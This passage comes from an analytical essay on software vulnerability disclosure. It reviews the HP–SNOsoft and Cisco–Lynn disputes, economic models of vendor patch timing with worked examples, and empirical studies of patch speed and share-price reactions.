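The outcry explains why HP dropped the threat, but probably not why it wrote the patch. CERT's note on the su flaw, *HP Tru64 UNIX "su" command vulnerable to buffer overflow* (Finlay, 2003), links to a patch document with 30 July in its file name. McCullagh's article appeared late that afternoon, so HP's engineers must have done much of the work before the press took an interest. The published exploit more likely prompted the patch, unless HP was right that it had learned of the flaw a day earlier and would have patched it as quickly without it.

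HP took longer to patch the remaining flaws. Hewlett-Packard's *SSRT2275 HP Tru64 UNIX* (2002) announced patches for more than thirty programs and libraries on 30 August, 49 days after the notice of 12 July and more than four months after SNOsoft's first approach. HP had missed the original 45-day deadline but met the extended one. On 4 September, with the patches already available, stripey published the details in *TRU64 formal disclosure from Snosoft* (2002). The gap between 13 and 49 days is weak evidence for publication, because HP had to repair and test one command in the first case and dozens of programs in the second.

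An older exploit complicates the comparison further. *Tru64 5* (K2, 2001) included code for an attack on su and was published in January 2001, some eighteen months before the dispute. When McCullagh asked whether a patch existed, HP's spokesman did not know. The vendor may have relied on a setting that stops the computer from running instructions in the part of memory where an overflow usually puts them. The July 2002 exploit got around that setting. If the vendor had left the flaw unfixed because of the setting, the first exploit achieved little, and the second mattered because it proved that the protection did not work.

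HP's letter also discouraged the private reporting the company said it wanted. Two days after the letter, an HP engineer asked the security firm Neohapsis for code to test a web server for an unrelated flaw. The firm's technology chief refused to release it, "definitely not to someone from HP", according to McWilliams. At the Black Hat conference, some researchers said they would now post their findings publicly instead of offering them to vendors.

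### Cisco and Michael Lynn, 2005

In January 2005 Cisco announced a flaw in IOS, the operating system of its routers, but refused to give details to Internet Security Systems (ISS), which wanted to protect its own customers. ISS asked its researcher Michael Lynn to find the flaw by reverse-engineering IOS. He found a different one, which he thought would let an attacker run programs on a router. In an interview, *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (Zetter, 2005), Lynn recalled that Cisco answered, "It is impossible to execute shell code on Cisco IOS." On 14 June he demonstrated the attack to two visitors from Cisco, and by his account an engineer who had helped design IOS was amazed.

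Cisco had already patched the flaw in April, as Lynn himself said on the day of his talk, according to Zetter (2005) in *Cisco Security Hole a Whopper*. He complained that Cisco had not told customers how serious the flaw was. Administrators seldom updated routers without a pressing reason, so many could have left the patch uninstalled. Cisco wanted him to wait until the following year, when it planned to release a new version of the system.

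ISS had submitted the talk to Black Hat but sided with Cisco in the weeks before the conference. eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* (2005) reported that the two companies had 20 pages cut from the printed proceedings. On 27 July Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Cisco and ISS sued him and the conference for copyright infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets, and the next day obtained an injunction against further disclosure. Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) called the disclosure irresponsible but promised customers a security advisory within a day.

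In its advisory of 29 July, Cisco (2005) listed the repaired versions and conceded that an attacker could potentially run their own code on a router. Naraine (2005), in *Cisco Comes Clean on Extent of IOS Flaw*, treated this as confirmation of Lynn's central claim. The talk cannot have caused the patch, which was already three months old, but it very probably caused the admission. Cisco had wanted to delay that admission until the next year but made it within two days of the talk.

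Cisco's advisory also showed that the flaw was harder to exploit than Lynn had implied. The attacker had to be on the same local network segment as the router, and the router had to be set up for IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing system. Lynn had told his audience that the flaw could lead to a "digital Pearl Harbor", and he said afterwards that he had wanted people to be "afraid a little bit" so that they would act. Customers learned about the flaw's limits only when Cisco had to answer him in detail.

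A second effect followed in November, when Cisco (2005) added checks on IOS's internal timers to make it harder to turn an overflow into control of the router. Lynn had shown a way to do this with one overflow that could work with others too, and Cisco attributed the change to continued research related to his demonstration. Some of this work may already have been under way, since an ISS researcher had told eWeek before the lawsuit ended that Cisco wanted time to make IOS "immune".

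Cisco's lawsuit failed to contain the details, which others put online within days, but it did burden the people involved. Lynn agreed to erase his research and keep the method secret, and the FBI investigated him. The organiser of Black Hat spent more than three months dealing with lawyers before the companies dropped the case. A researcher less willing to fight might have cancelled the talk, and Cisco's customers would then have waited longer for the advisory.

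### Selection, testimony and cause

These disputes became known because they went badly. Suppose researchers report 100 flaws, and the vendor quietly fixes 95 and quarrels over five. Journalists will write about the five, and a history of disclosure based on their articles will make the vendor look obstructive. HP acted on 17 earlier vulnerabilities before publication, and Cisco did the same with its April patch, but the press mentioned these only because a quarrel over something else drew reporters in.

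Published cases can also understate vendor neglect. If a vendor ignores a private report and the researcher gives up, there is no dispute for anyone to write about. We know about the flaw that sat with Sun and CERT for two years only because Shostack happened to recall it. Case histories therefore can't show how often vendors neglect secret flaws.

Much of the testimony comes from one side. The claim that HP dismissed SNOsoft's reports depends on Desautels's account, and the claim that Cisco called an attack impossible depends on Lynn's. HP's executives declined to comment. Goerzen and Coleman's description of Microsoft as stonewalling its critics is based on interviews with participants. Sympathetic writers repeated such accounts. Schneier (2005), in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, quoted Lynn's remark that Cisco and ISS "would rather the world be at risk, I guess".

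The researchers also had something to gain. SNOsoft wanted a contract, and Desautels said that its website went from about 1,500 hits a week to nearly a million. Lynn ended his talk by asking whether anyone could give him a job. These motives don't make their accounts false, but the dated documents from CERT and the vendors deserve more weight because they can show when a patch appeared, even though they seldom show why.

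Even if the dates are accurate, publication on Bugtraq may not have caused HP to respond faster. Desautels conceded that when he first wrote, HP was busy with the Compaq merger and still deciding which products to keep. That could explain why it responded slowly in the spring and faster in the summer.

Comparing two flaws from the same vendor removes some of these differences, but not all. Jericho (2001) pointed out in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue* that Microsoft took two days to fix a serious flaw in its Passport login service after a researcher published an exploit, but ten weeks to produce a patch for a Windows networking feature called UPnP. The UPnP patch then crashed some machines, which weakens Mark Miller's case for giving vendors more time. However, the comparison is an unfair test of speed because Microsoft ran Passport on its own servers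 and could switch the service off while it worked on a fix, whereas the UPnP patch had to run on customers' computers.

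## Economic models of when a vendor patches

HP patched one flaw 13 days after an exploit for it appeared on Bugtraq in July 2002, but no one can know whether or when it would have done so without the post. Economists have instead modeled when a vendor that cares only about its own costs would release a patch under different disclosure rules. These models can't establish how real vendors behave, but they show which assumptions the argument for publication depends on.

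### The model of Arora, Telang and Xu

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) describes a game between a vendor and a "social planner", a body such as CERT/CC that acts in the public interest. The planner learns of a flaw on day 0, tells the vendor, and sets a deadline of T days, after which it will publish the flaw. The vendor knows T and chooses the day τ on which to release a patch.

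Two costs depend on when the vendor releases the patch, τ. The cost of the patch, C(τ), falls as the vendor takes longer, since a rushed patch means overtime and engineers pulled off other work. The users' loss from attacks, L, depends on both τ and the deadline, T. Attackers learn of the flaw on day T unless they rediscover it sooner, and users are exposed from the day attackers learn of it until the patch arrives.

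The vendor bears all of the patch cost but only a fraction λ (lambda) of the users' loss, through lost sales or a damaged reputation. It therefore picks τ to minimise

C(τ) + λL(τ, T).

The planner wants to minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T), which includes the whole loss. It cannot order the vendor to patch, so it can influence τ only through T.

When λ is below 1, the vendor waits too long because it doesn't count all of the users' loss, which is the externality in Schneier's argument. Each extra day of work saves the vendor money and adds to the users' expected loss. For society, waiting stops being worthwhile once the added loss equals the saving, but a vendor with a λ of 1/8 keeps waiting until the added loss is eight times the saving.

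A shorter deadline pushes the vendor to patch earlier. Attackers might know about the flaw before the deadline, but they certainly do after it, so the vendor's share of the loss then rises faster and an earlier patch becomes worth paying for. The drawback is that users are exposed between publication and patch. Arora and colleagues find that the planner should accept some of that risk and set a shorter deadline than the vendor would like.

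### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a patch that takes the vendor τ days costs 2,000/τ, or 100 at 20 days and 50 at 40. Because attacks spread, users' losses equal the square of the number of days they are exposed, so they lose 1 after one day and 100 after ten. The vendor bears one eighth of the loss. Attackers are equally likely to rediscover the flaw on any of the next 1,000 days, a chance of 0.1% a day.

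Under permanent secrecy, users lose something only if attackers rediscover the flaw before the patch. Rediscovery has a probability of 0.001 on each possible day s, so summing (τ − s)² over those days, weighted by that probability, gives an expected loss of about τ³/3,000. The vendor minimises the cost of the patch plus its one-eighth share of this loss, or 2,000/τ + τ³/24,000. This sum is smallest when one more day would save as much on the patch as it adds to the vendor's share of the loss, which happens when 2,000/τ² equals τ²/8,000. Then τ⁴ is 16 million, so the vendor patches after about 63 days and users have an expected loss of about 84. A vendor that bore the whole loss would have patched after about 38 days.

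If the planner publishes at once, users lose τ² and the vendor minimises 2,000/τ + τ²/8, so it now patches after 20 days. But attackers have known about the flaw for all 20 days, and users lose 400.

With a 30-day deadline, the vendor patches after about 36 days, and users' losses total about 48. Roughly 15 of that total comes from the chance that attackers rediscover the flaw before publication, and 33 comes from the six days between publication and the patch.

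| Policy | Day of patch | Patch cost | Users' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | 63 | 32 | 84 | 116 |
| 60-day deadline | 60 | 33 | 74 | 107 |
| 43-day deadline | 46 | 44 | 40 | 84 |
| 30-day deadline | 36 | 56 | 48 | 104 |
| Instant publication | 20 | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Instant publication produces the fastest patch but by far the most harm, so evidence that publication speeds up patches doesn't by itself show that it helps users. The deadlines do better than either instant publication or secrecy. A 60-day deadline is only three days shorter than the time the vendor would have taken anyway, yet it lowers the users' loss from 84 to 74, since the patch follows publication within half a day. The lowest total comes from a deadline of about 43 days. A 30-day deadline is still better than secrecy, though by a smaller margin once the extra cost of the patch is included.

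All of this assumes that the vendor believes the planner will publish on the stated date. Suppose the vendor thinks the planner is bluffing, prepares a patch for day 63, and cannot speed up when the details appear on day 30. Users then face a month of attacks and an expected loss of more than 1,100. A threat to publish that the vendor doesn't believe can do more damage than publishing without warning, which makes the vendor start hurrying on the first day.

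In the example, the patch always comes a little after the deadline because the days of exposure are squared, so the first few add little to the loss. If users instead lost a flat 20 for every exposed day, the vendor facing a 30-day deadline would release its patch on day 30, and the users' expected loss would be only 9. Arora and colleagues also find that the patch sometimes coincides with disclosure. Real vendors seem to work close to their deadlines too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found yearly median patch times of 96 to 119 days at a programme that allows 120.

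### How the result depends on rediscovery

The example's rediscovery rate implies about a 36% chance of rediscovery within a year, but estimates of the real rate differ several-fold. The following results change only that rate.

| Chance of rediscovery per day | Day of patch under secrecy | Users' loss under secrecy | Day of patch with 30-day deadline | Users' loss with 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
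| None | No patch | 0 | 36 | 38 |
| 0.01% | 112 | 47 | 36 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 84 | 36 | 48 |
| 1% | 36 | 150 | 33 | 124 |

Secrecy is the best policy if nobody else will ever find the flaw. The vendor never writes a patch, nobody suffers, and a deadline would only create attacks. If the chance of rediscovery is 0.01% a day, a 30-day deadline slightly lowers the users' loss but raises the total cost from 65 under secrecy to 94, because the hurried patch costs three times as much. A 100-day deadline does better than secrecy, lowering the total to 54. A low rate of rediscovery is therefore a reason to lengthen the deadline, not to remove it, unless the rate is zero.

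If attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each day, the best disclosure deadline is under four weeks. In the extreme case, where attackers already know about the flaw on day 0, secrecy protects nobody. The vendor patches after 20 days under every policy, and users lose 400 whether or not anyone publishes. Any steps that publication lets users take to protect themselves are then a benefit with no offsetting loss.

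Under secrecy, a tenfold rise in the rediscovery rate doesn't even double the users' loss, because the vendor sees the greater danger and patches sooner. This result favors secrecy because it assumes that the vendor suffers as much from attacks through an unpublished flaw as from attacks through a published one. Schneier argued that a secret flaw costs the vendor almost nothing. Customers who don't know the flaw exists can hardly blame the vendor for a break-in. If the vendor's share of the loss is only 1/80 while the flaw is secret, the vendor waits 112 days to patch at the original rediscovery rate, and users lose 474, which is more than they lose under instant publication.

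In this model, full disclosure without warning can still be justified, but only if attackers already know most of the flaws or vendors feel almost no pressure to patch until a flaw is public. Weld Pond's account of researchers who never meant to publish suggests that some vendors in 2000 felt that little pressure.

Suppose that publishing working exploit code along with the details makes every exposed day four times as harmful. Under instant publication, the vendor then patches in less than 13 days instead of 20, but the users' loss rises from 400 to 635. The vendor patches faster only because its customers suffer more harm, and it bears one eighth of that harm.

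### Patch quality and workarounds

Mark Miller of Microsoft had objected that a vendor in a hurry writes worse patches. Arora and colleagues extend their model to address this, letting the vendor choose the quality of the patch and assuming that more users install a patch if it is good. They find that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. This is plausible, since the vendor may use the extra time to save money rather than test. The finding does not refute Miller, who was describing patches that his engineers had to finish after the details were public.

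In another extension, some users can protect themselves with workarounds, as Rauch wanted administrators to be able to do. Publication then does less damage, so the planner can set a shorter deadline. But users who protect themselves also give the vendor less reason to patch quickly. In the worked example with instant publication, suppose that half of the users (by value at risk) have a workaround. The vendor patches after 25 days instead of 20, and the loss of the other half rises from 200 to about 317. Total loss still falls, from 400 to about 317, but Arora and colleagues show that the total cost to society can rise in other cases.

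Most of the administrators who read Bugtraq could use a workaround. Their support for immediate publication may have been rational for them, but it may also have left less expert users worse off, which was one of Ranum's complaints.

### A patch without a deadline

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. In their model, too, a coordinator minimises the loss to society by choosing how long to give the vendor. When a flaw affects a single vendor, the best policy always gets a patch released. But they deny that the threat of publication is the reason, and show that giving the vendor no time limit can be enough to ensure a patch.

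Cavusoglu and colleagues ask *whether* the vendor will release a patch, while Arora and colleagues ask *when*, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. In the worked example, the chance of rediscovery leads the vendor to patch on day 63 even without a deadline, and a deadline makes it patch sooner.

The models' results also depend on what they assume about costs and users. In the worked example, delay always saves the vendor money, so the vendor always delays somewhat and a deadline can shorten the delay. Suppose instead that a patch costs the vendor a flat 10 however long it takes, and that leaving the flaw unpatched and secret would eventually cost it 15. The vendor will then write the patch without a threat of disclosure. Now suppose there is a deadline, after which most customers would read the details and switch off the vulnerable feature. If this lowers the vendor's expected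 cost from attacks to 6, the patch costs more than it saves, and the vendor no longer has a reason to write it. These figures are also invented, but the result fits the general finding of Cavusoglu and colleagues that the best policy depends on the risk before and after disclosure, what it costs users to protect themselves, and the vendor's incentives.

Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on the flaw. Repairing dozens of Tru64 programs surely cost HP more the faster it had to work. The cost of programming a one-line fix to a length check hardly depends on the deadline, though the cost of testing it on every supported system still might.

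The result counts against Schneier's 2006 claim that only full disclosure makes vendors act. It counts much less against his later defence of the threat to publish, since the threat may still speed up a patch that would have come anyway. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a paper on the rewards that vendors pay for reports of flaws, cites both models to explain when coordination and a grace period minimise the loss to society.

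Cavusoglu and colleagues also find that when several vendors share a flaw, as happened with the sendmail hole of 1993, no policy can guarantee that every one of them will release a patch. In their model, warning selected users before the patch is ready, much as the Zardoz list tried to do, does not necessarily make society better off. The model covers the release of information about a vulnerability but not the release of attack tools, so it can't be used to judge whether Bugtraq was right to welcome exploit programs.

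### Vendors that keep quiet

In the models so far, an outsider decides whether to publish a flaw, but in *Network Security*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010) leave that decision to the vendor. A vendor that announces a flaw and issues an update protects only the users who install it, and the announcement helps attackers work out how to attack everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that a vendor may stay silent even when disclosure would be better for society.

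An invented example shows how this can happen even if buyers understand the risk perfectly. A vendor sells one program at one price to 40 large firms, which would each lose 50 in an attack, and 60 small users, who would each lose 10. Installing an update costs a customer 12 in time and disruption, so the firms will install it and the small users won't. If the vendor says nothing, attackers still have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, so expected losses are 25 for each firm and 5 for each small user, or 1,300 in total. If the vendor discloses the flaw, each firm loses 12 by updating and each small user loses 10 in the attack, for a total of 1,080, which is 220 less.

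To keep selling to the small users, the vendor can charge no more than they will pay. Disclosure would raise their expected loss by 5, forcing the vendor to cut the price by 5 for all 100 customers. The vendor stays silent because disclosing would lose it 500.

This answers part of Ben Liddicott's objection that vendors already bear the cost of insecurity through the price. They do, but the price reflects the losses of the customers closest to not buying, which can be very different from the average loss. The example also shows why compulsory disclosure would not always help. If attackers had only a 30% chance of finding the flaw themselves, silence would cost customers a total of 780, and the vendor would be right to say nothing.

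Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar condition from the attacker's side. It models a game in which a hacker decides whether to search for a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet, and users decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes the hacker little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, he might never have looked for the flaw, and disclosure reveals it to him anyway.

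The people who find flaws have incentives too. Ranum thought that most of them published to get attention. In *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby show that full public disclosure can be an equilibrium among users who want only to minimise their own losses, meaning that none of them could do better by keeping quiet while the others behave as they do. Under certain conditions, it also benefits society. A desire for attention is therefore not needed to explain publication, though the model doesn't establish why any particular person posted to Bugtraq.

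### Slow installation and faster attackers

The worked example overstates the benefit of deadlines by assuming that the damage stops on the day the patch comes out. Users take weeks to install patches, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the vendor changed. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) that coordinated disclosure works if attackers don't yet know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before someone rediscovers it, and most users can install the patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. They think AI is weakening all three conditions because attackers and defenders have access to the same models.

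Their own model is a race in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which about 11% of machines receive it each week. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive one from the shipped patch. Each step has a certain chance of success each week, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average. With the rates given for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the defender takes about 35 weeks on average to ship a patch, and the attacker takes 39 to produce an exploit independently. With the rates for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, the defender takes about 10 weeks and the attacker 7, so the attacker is now faster on average.

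Landolt and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts and estimate these rates from benchmark results. The rates were not measured, so the figures in weeks should not be taken literally. The structure of the race is more persuasive than the numbers. In the paper's model, users do not install patches faster when the software that writes them gets faster, and a disclosure deadline puts pressure only on the vendor.

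## Statistical studies of patching speed and share prices

In the 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu, a vendor patches sooner when it expects the flaw to be published, and how much sooner depends on how much of its users' loss it bears. Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang also worked on a study that looked for these effects in data on how long vendors took to patch. Telang and Sunil Wattal measured how far a vendor's share price fell when the press reported a flaw.

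### Patch times before and after disclosure

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Their data cover 420 vulnerabilities and 310 vendors between 2000 and 2003. Because one flaw often affected several vendors, they analysed 1,429 pairs, each made up of one vulnerability and one vendor.

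Their main result is a hazard ratio, a statistic common in medical survival research. The hazard is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't already done so. Suppose 100 flaws are still secret and unpatched one morning, and vendors patch two of them that day, so the hazard is 2%. If vendors also patch five of 100 unpatched flaws that are equally old but already public, the hazard for that group is 5%, and the hazard ratio is 2.5.

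Arora and colleagues found that on any given day, a vendor was 2.45 times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. From this they estimated an expected wait of 28 days with instant disclosure and 63 days without disclosure. They also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster than mild ones, and that open-source vendors were faster than the rest.

Getting a patch 35 days sooner is a large improvement, but users spend the remaining 28 days exposed to attackers who have read about the flaw. If attacks run at a steady rate, instant publication reduces total damage only when attackers do at least 44% (28/63) as much damage per day while the flaw is secret as they do after it is published.

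### Why the simple averages run the other way

The simple averages in the same paper seem to contradict its conclusion. Vendors took 34 days on average to patch undisclosed flaws, but averaged between 49 and 61 days for disclosed ones.

Much of this difference could come from how the groups are formed. An undisclosed flaw counts towards the average only if the vendor patched it, because otherwise there is no patch date to average. If the vendor does nothing and someone publishes the flaw, it moves to the disclosed group, and its long delay counts towards that group's average.

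Comparing average patching times for secret and published flaws can make publication appear to slow vendors down when it speeds them up. In an invented example, researchers report 1,000 flaws privately and publish each one after 45 days if it is still unpatched. On any day, vendors have a 2% chance of patching a secret flaw and a 5% chance of patching a public one. They patch about 600 flaws before publication, after an average of 20 days, and the other 400 after an average of about 65 days. Those 400 would have taken about 95 days on average if they had stayed secret.

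Arora and colleagues deal with this problem by letting a flaw's status change over time. A flaw that was secret for 45 days and then public for 20 counts as secret for the first 45 days and public for the next 20. They then compare secret and public flaws that have gone unpatched for the same number of days, so a vendor's delay before publication is not attributed to publication.

This method can't remove every difference between the flaws, because nobody chose at random which ones to disclose. Researchers may publish the flaws that a vendor is neglecting. The disclosed group would then contain the most reluctant vendors, and the ratio would understate the effect of publication. The ratio would overstate the effect if criminals were already using a flaw and their attacks both led someone to publish it and made the vendor hurry. Adjusting for severity helps with both problems but can't solve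 them, since two equally severe flaws can differ in how hard they are to fix and in how many attackers know about them.

Deadlines also complicate the comparison. Under CERT's 45-day policy, a vendor could plan to have its patch ready on the day of publication. The chance of a patch would then jump around that day, even though the vendor had been preparing it for six weeks. Expecting publication would also speed up some patches before the deadline, so vendors sure of permanent secrecy could have taken much longer than 63 days.

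The 1,429 pairs are also not all independent. Each flaw affected 3.4 vendors on average, and a public notice about a shared flaw exposes all of them at once. If one flaw was unusually easy to fix or drew unusual attention, that would affect the results for several pairs.

### CERT, SecurityFocus and exploit code

The ratio was higher for flaws disclosed by CERT (3.91) than for those disclosed through SecurityFocus (2.34). This fits poorly with the view that exploit code is the main reason disclosure speeds up patching, since CERT refused to distribute exploit details and Bugtraq welcomed them. But the two channels differed in other ways. CERT dealt directly with vendors and could tell them in advance when it would disclose a flaw, while Bugtraq didn't require its members to give notice. CERT's advisories also carried official authority, and CERT may have picked flaws that vendors would have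 fixed quickly anyway.

The study measures the effect of disclosure without separating Bugtraq posts that included a working exploit from those that only described the flaw. Its ratio of 2.45 therefore doesn't show whether researchers needed to publish exploit code to put pressure on vendors or whether a description was enough.

### A re-analysis with the sign reversed

Arora and colleagues made their data available, and the blogger Derek Jones reanalysed it in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016). His graph shows the same raw pattern, with public flaws staying unpatched for longer than private ones. He suggested that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. Both this explanation and the grouping problem described above could be true.

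Jones used a Cox model, a standard method for estimating hazard ratios, to allow for severity. He concluded that patches for privately disclosed flaws took 35% longer to appear, which would support Arora and colleagues, but his printed output appears to show that those patches came sooner.

Jones models the release of a patch as the event, so a positive coefficient means a higher daily chance of a patch and a shorter wait. He describes his disclosure variable as 1 for private and 0 for public, and his average coefficient for it is about 0.3. Since e^0.3 is 1.35, private flaws had a 35% higher chance of a patch on any given day. He seems to have read this as a 35% longer wait, which would be the right direction only if the variable were actually coded 1 for public and 0 for private.

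The effect also changed greatly over time, which the average doesn't show. His coefficients imply that, among flaws of average severity, a private flaw was about 2.8 times as likely as a public one to be patched on any given day in the earliest part of the data, 1.4 times as likely in 2002, and 0.7 times as likely in 2003. If the coding is as he describes it, public flaws were patched faster only in 2003, the last year of the data.

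The patch count in Jones's model is also a problem. It is 2,081, but the original study had only 1,429 pairs, and each pair can produce at most one patch. He may have used a larger data set or counted some patches twice. When a flaw becomes public before it is patched, the analyst has to split its history into a secret part and a public part, and record the patch only at the end of the public part. Recording it at the end of both would make vendors look far quicker to patch secret flaws than they were. Jones himself called the model's general quality very poor. His work confirms that the simple averages are unfavorable to publication, but it gives no reason to change the estimate of 2.45.

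### Microsoft's patch times

Arora and colleagues checked their result on 99 Microsoft flaws. Microsoft took an average of 62 days to patch flaws disclosed early and 130 days to patch the others. In this sample, the simple averages point in the same direction as the main estimate. Looking at a single vendor removes differences between companies, although one vendor's flaws can still differ in how hard they are to fix.

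Brian Krebs of the Washington Post compiled similar figures from three years of Microsoft's security advisories. According to The Register's *Zero-day WMF flaw underscores patch problems* (2006), he found that Microsoft took an average of three months to fix flaws reported privately in 2003, and four and a half months in 2004 and 2005. Its average for publicly disclosed flaws fell from 71 days in 2003 to 46 in 2005. These averages are so close to those for the 99 flaws that the two sets of data probably overlap, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent confirmations.

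The figures for publicly disclosed flaws depend on very few cases. The Register reported that Microsoft learned of eight critical flaws through public disclosure in 2003 and four in 2005. If the 2005 average covers only those four flaws, one patch that took a month longer would have raised it by more than a week. Krebs also counted attacks already in progress as public disclosures. Microsoft may therefore have patched some of these flaws quickly in response to criminals, who would have attacked its customers whether or not a researcher published anything.

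The slower response to private reports fits what nedu, the reader of Schneier's blog, predicted: that coordinated disclosure would weaken the threat it relied on. As more researchers agreed to tell Microsoft first, its average response time to them rose by half. But Microsoft may have spent the extra time on testing, as Mark Miller of its response centre said it did when the details were still private.

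Microsoft could move much faster in an emergency, as it did with a flaw in the Windows Meta File (WMF) format. Attackers were already using the flaw when the company learned of it, or began soon afterwards. Microsoft had a candidate patch in less than 24 hours and released the finished version nine days after first hearing of the problem. It spent most of the time in between testing the patch with every supported version of Windows and hundreds of applications. More than 200 people worked on the fix. Kevin Kean, the response centre's director, defended even this delay, arguing that customers would stop installing patches they couldn't trust.

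So Microsoft could have patched many private flaws in far less than four and a half months, but only at a much higher cost. The WMF case also supports Rauch's point about giving users the means to act for themselves. The programmer Ilfak Guilfanov wrote an unofficial patch, and tens of thousands of people downloaded it before Microsoft's was ready.

### Later data on patch times

Some later studies of patch times examine other influences on vendors. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, used the same general method to examine how features of the flaw, patch, software and vendor affect the time to release. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied ten years of web browser flaws to see whether competition changes how vendors handle them.

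Recent data on open-source software show that a fix now usually comes before disclosure. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found this for most flaws in software libraries, the shared components from which programmers build larger programs. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating exploits automatically from patches, used a much larger sample. It retrieved patches from the code-hosting site GitHub for 26,803 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In 97.1% of cases, developers had committed the fix before the flaw was published in the catalogue. The median gap was 18 days.

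This percentage probably makes developers look better than they are. The sample includes only flaws with a patch on GitHub, so it excludes flaws that developers ignored. A flaw may also be public on a mailing list for some time before it gets a catalogue entry, and *PoCEvolve* uses the date of the entry. Still, the figures show how much has changed since Arora and colleagues collected their data. Fewer than 800 flaws in the sample became public before their fix, which leaves few cases for studying how developers behave after publication.

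Developers might fix flaws before they are made public because they would do so anyway, or because they expect someone to publish, and the order of events is the same in both cases. On GitHub, attackers can also read the fix during those 18 days.

Commercial software is harder to study because the necessary dates are missing. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examined open records for 3,756 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Only 590 had a patch date, and more than 500 of those dates came from Red Hat and Microsoft. None of the 3,756 records showed when the flaw was reported to the vendor, so the time from report to patch can't be calculated. CERT's notes used to supply such dates, as in the Hewlett-Packard dispute. Researchers repeating the 2010 study on current flaws would have to get the report dates from vendors or from the people who reported the flaws.

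### Share prices after announcements

Schneier assumes that publicity hurts the vendor. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, tested this on 146 vulnerability announcements about 18 listed companies between January 1999 and May 2004. They took the announcements from newspapers, news wires, the technology site News.com and CERT's advisories, and left out any that coincided with other important news about the company, such as a merger.

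Their method, an event study, compares a share's movement on the day of the news with the movement expected from the market as a whole. For each announcement, they used 160 earlier trading days to estimate how the vendor's shares normally moved with the NASDAQ index. If a share would normally rise 1% given the index's movement that day but rises only 0.4%, its abnormal return is −0.6%.

The average abnormal return was −0.63%, a loss of about $860 million in market value per announcement, and returns were negative in 64% of cases. A fall this large would be unlikely if announcements had no effect (p = 0.01). Telang and Wattal cite one study that found a fall of 0.81% after car recalls and another that found a fall of 2.1% for companies whose own systems were broken into. Customers who were attacked seem to have lost a larger share of their market value than vendors did when a flaw became known,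 roughly as the externality argument would predict.

Ranum had called public humiliation a "flea-bite" for vendors that don't care about security. A loss of $860 million in a day seems worse than that, but it may not have lasted. Share prices fell by an average of 0.8% over the ten days after an announcement, but they vary so much over ten days for other reasons that the fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Microsoft accounted for almost half the announcements, and its shares fell by 0.28% on average, compared with 0.91% for the other vendors. The effect was also weaker in 2003–04 than in the preceding years. Investors may have grown used to such news, in which case the pressure on vendors had begun to fade.

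The choice of announcements could bias the average either way. Some flaws appeared on Bugtraq before they reached the press, so part of the bad news may already have been in the share price. But newspapers report only the flaws their editors find important. A Bugtraq post that no newspaper picked up would probably have lowered the vendor's share price by much less than 0.63%.

A vendor lost more market value if it had no patch ready. The simple averages were −1.49% without a patch and −0.37% with one. After adjusting for severity, the type of attack, the period and other factors, Telang and Wattal put the difference at 0.83 percentage points (p = 0.04). Their text gives the share of announcements with a patch as about 76%. Their tables give 24%, which seems to be a slip, because only the 76% figure is consistent with the overall average of −0.63%. The result for missing patches therefore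 depends on roughly 35 announcements.

This difference gives a vendor a financial reason to finish its patch before the details come out, and helps explain why vendors preferred coordinated disclosure. It doesn't show that vendors acted on that reason, because share prices reflect what investors expect, and Telang and Wattal did not examine how quickly any vendor worked.

An exploit was publicly available for 22% of the announcements. Vendors lost a further 0.5 percentage points in those cases, but with p = 0.24 the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a further loss of about 1.3 points to a slightly smaller loss than usual. The sample is too small to tell whether investors cared about exploit code. Even a clear result would not have shown whether exploit code leads vendors to release patches sooner.

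Telang and Wattal expected investors to be more forgiving when a vendor discovered its own flaw, but found no evidence of this. They concluded that vendors may be better off keeping quiet, including fixes in larger updates that give few details, and announcing a patch only if someone else has disclosed the flaw. Choi and colleagues later showed in theory how silence can benefit a vendor. A vendor that keeps quiet may patch quickly and do well in a study of patch times, while its customers never learn that the flaw existed.

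## Evidence on the harm done by publication

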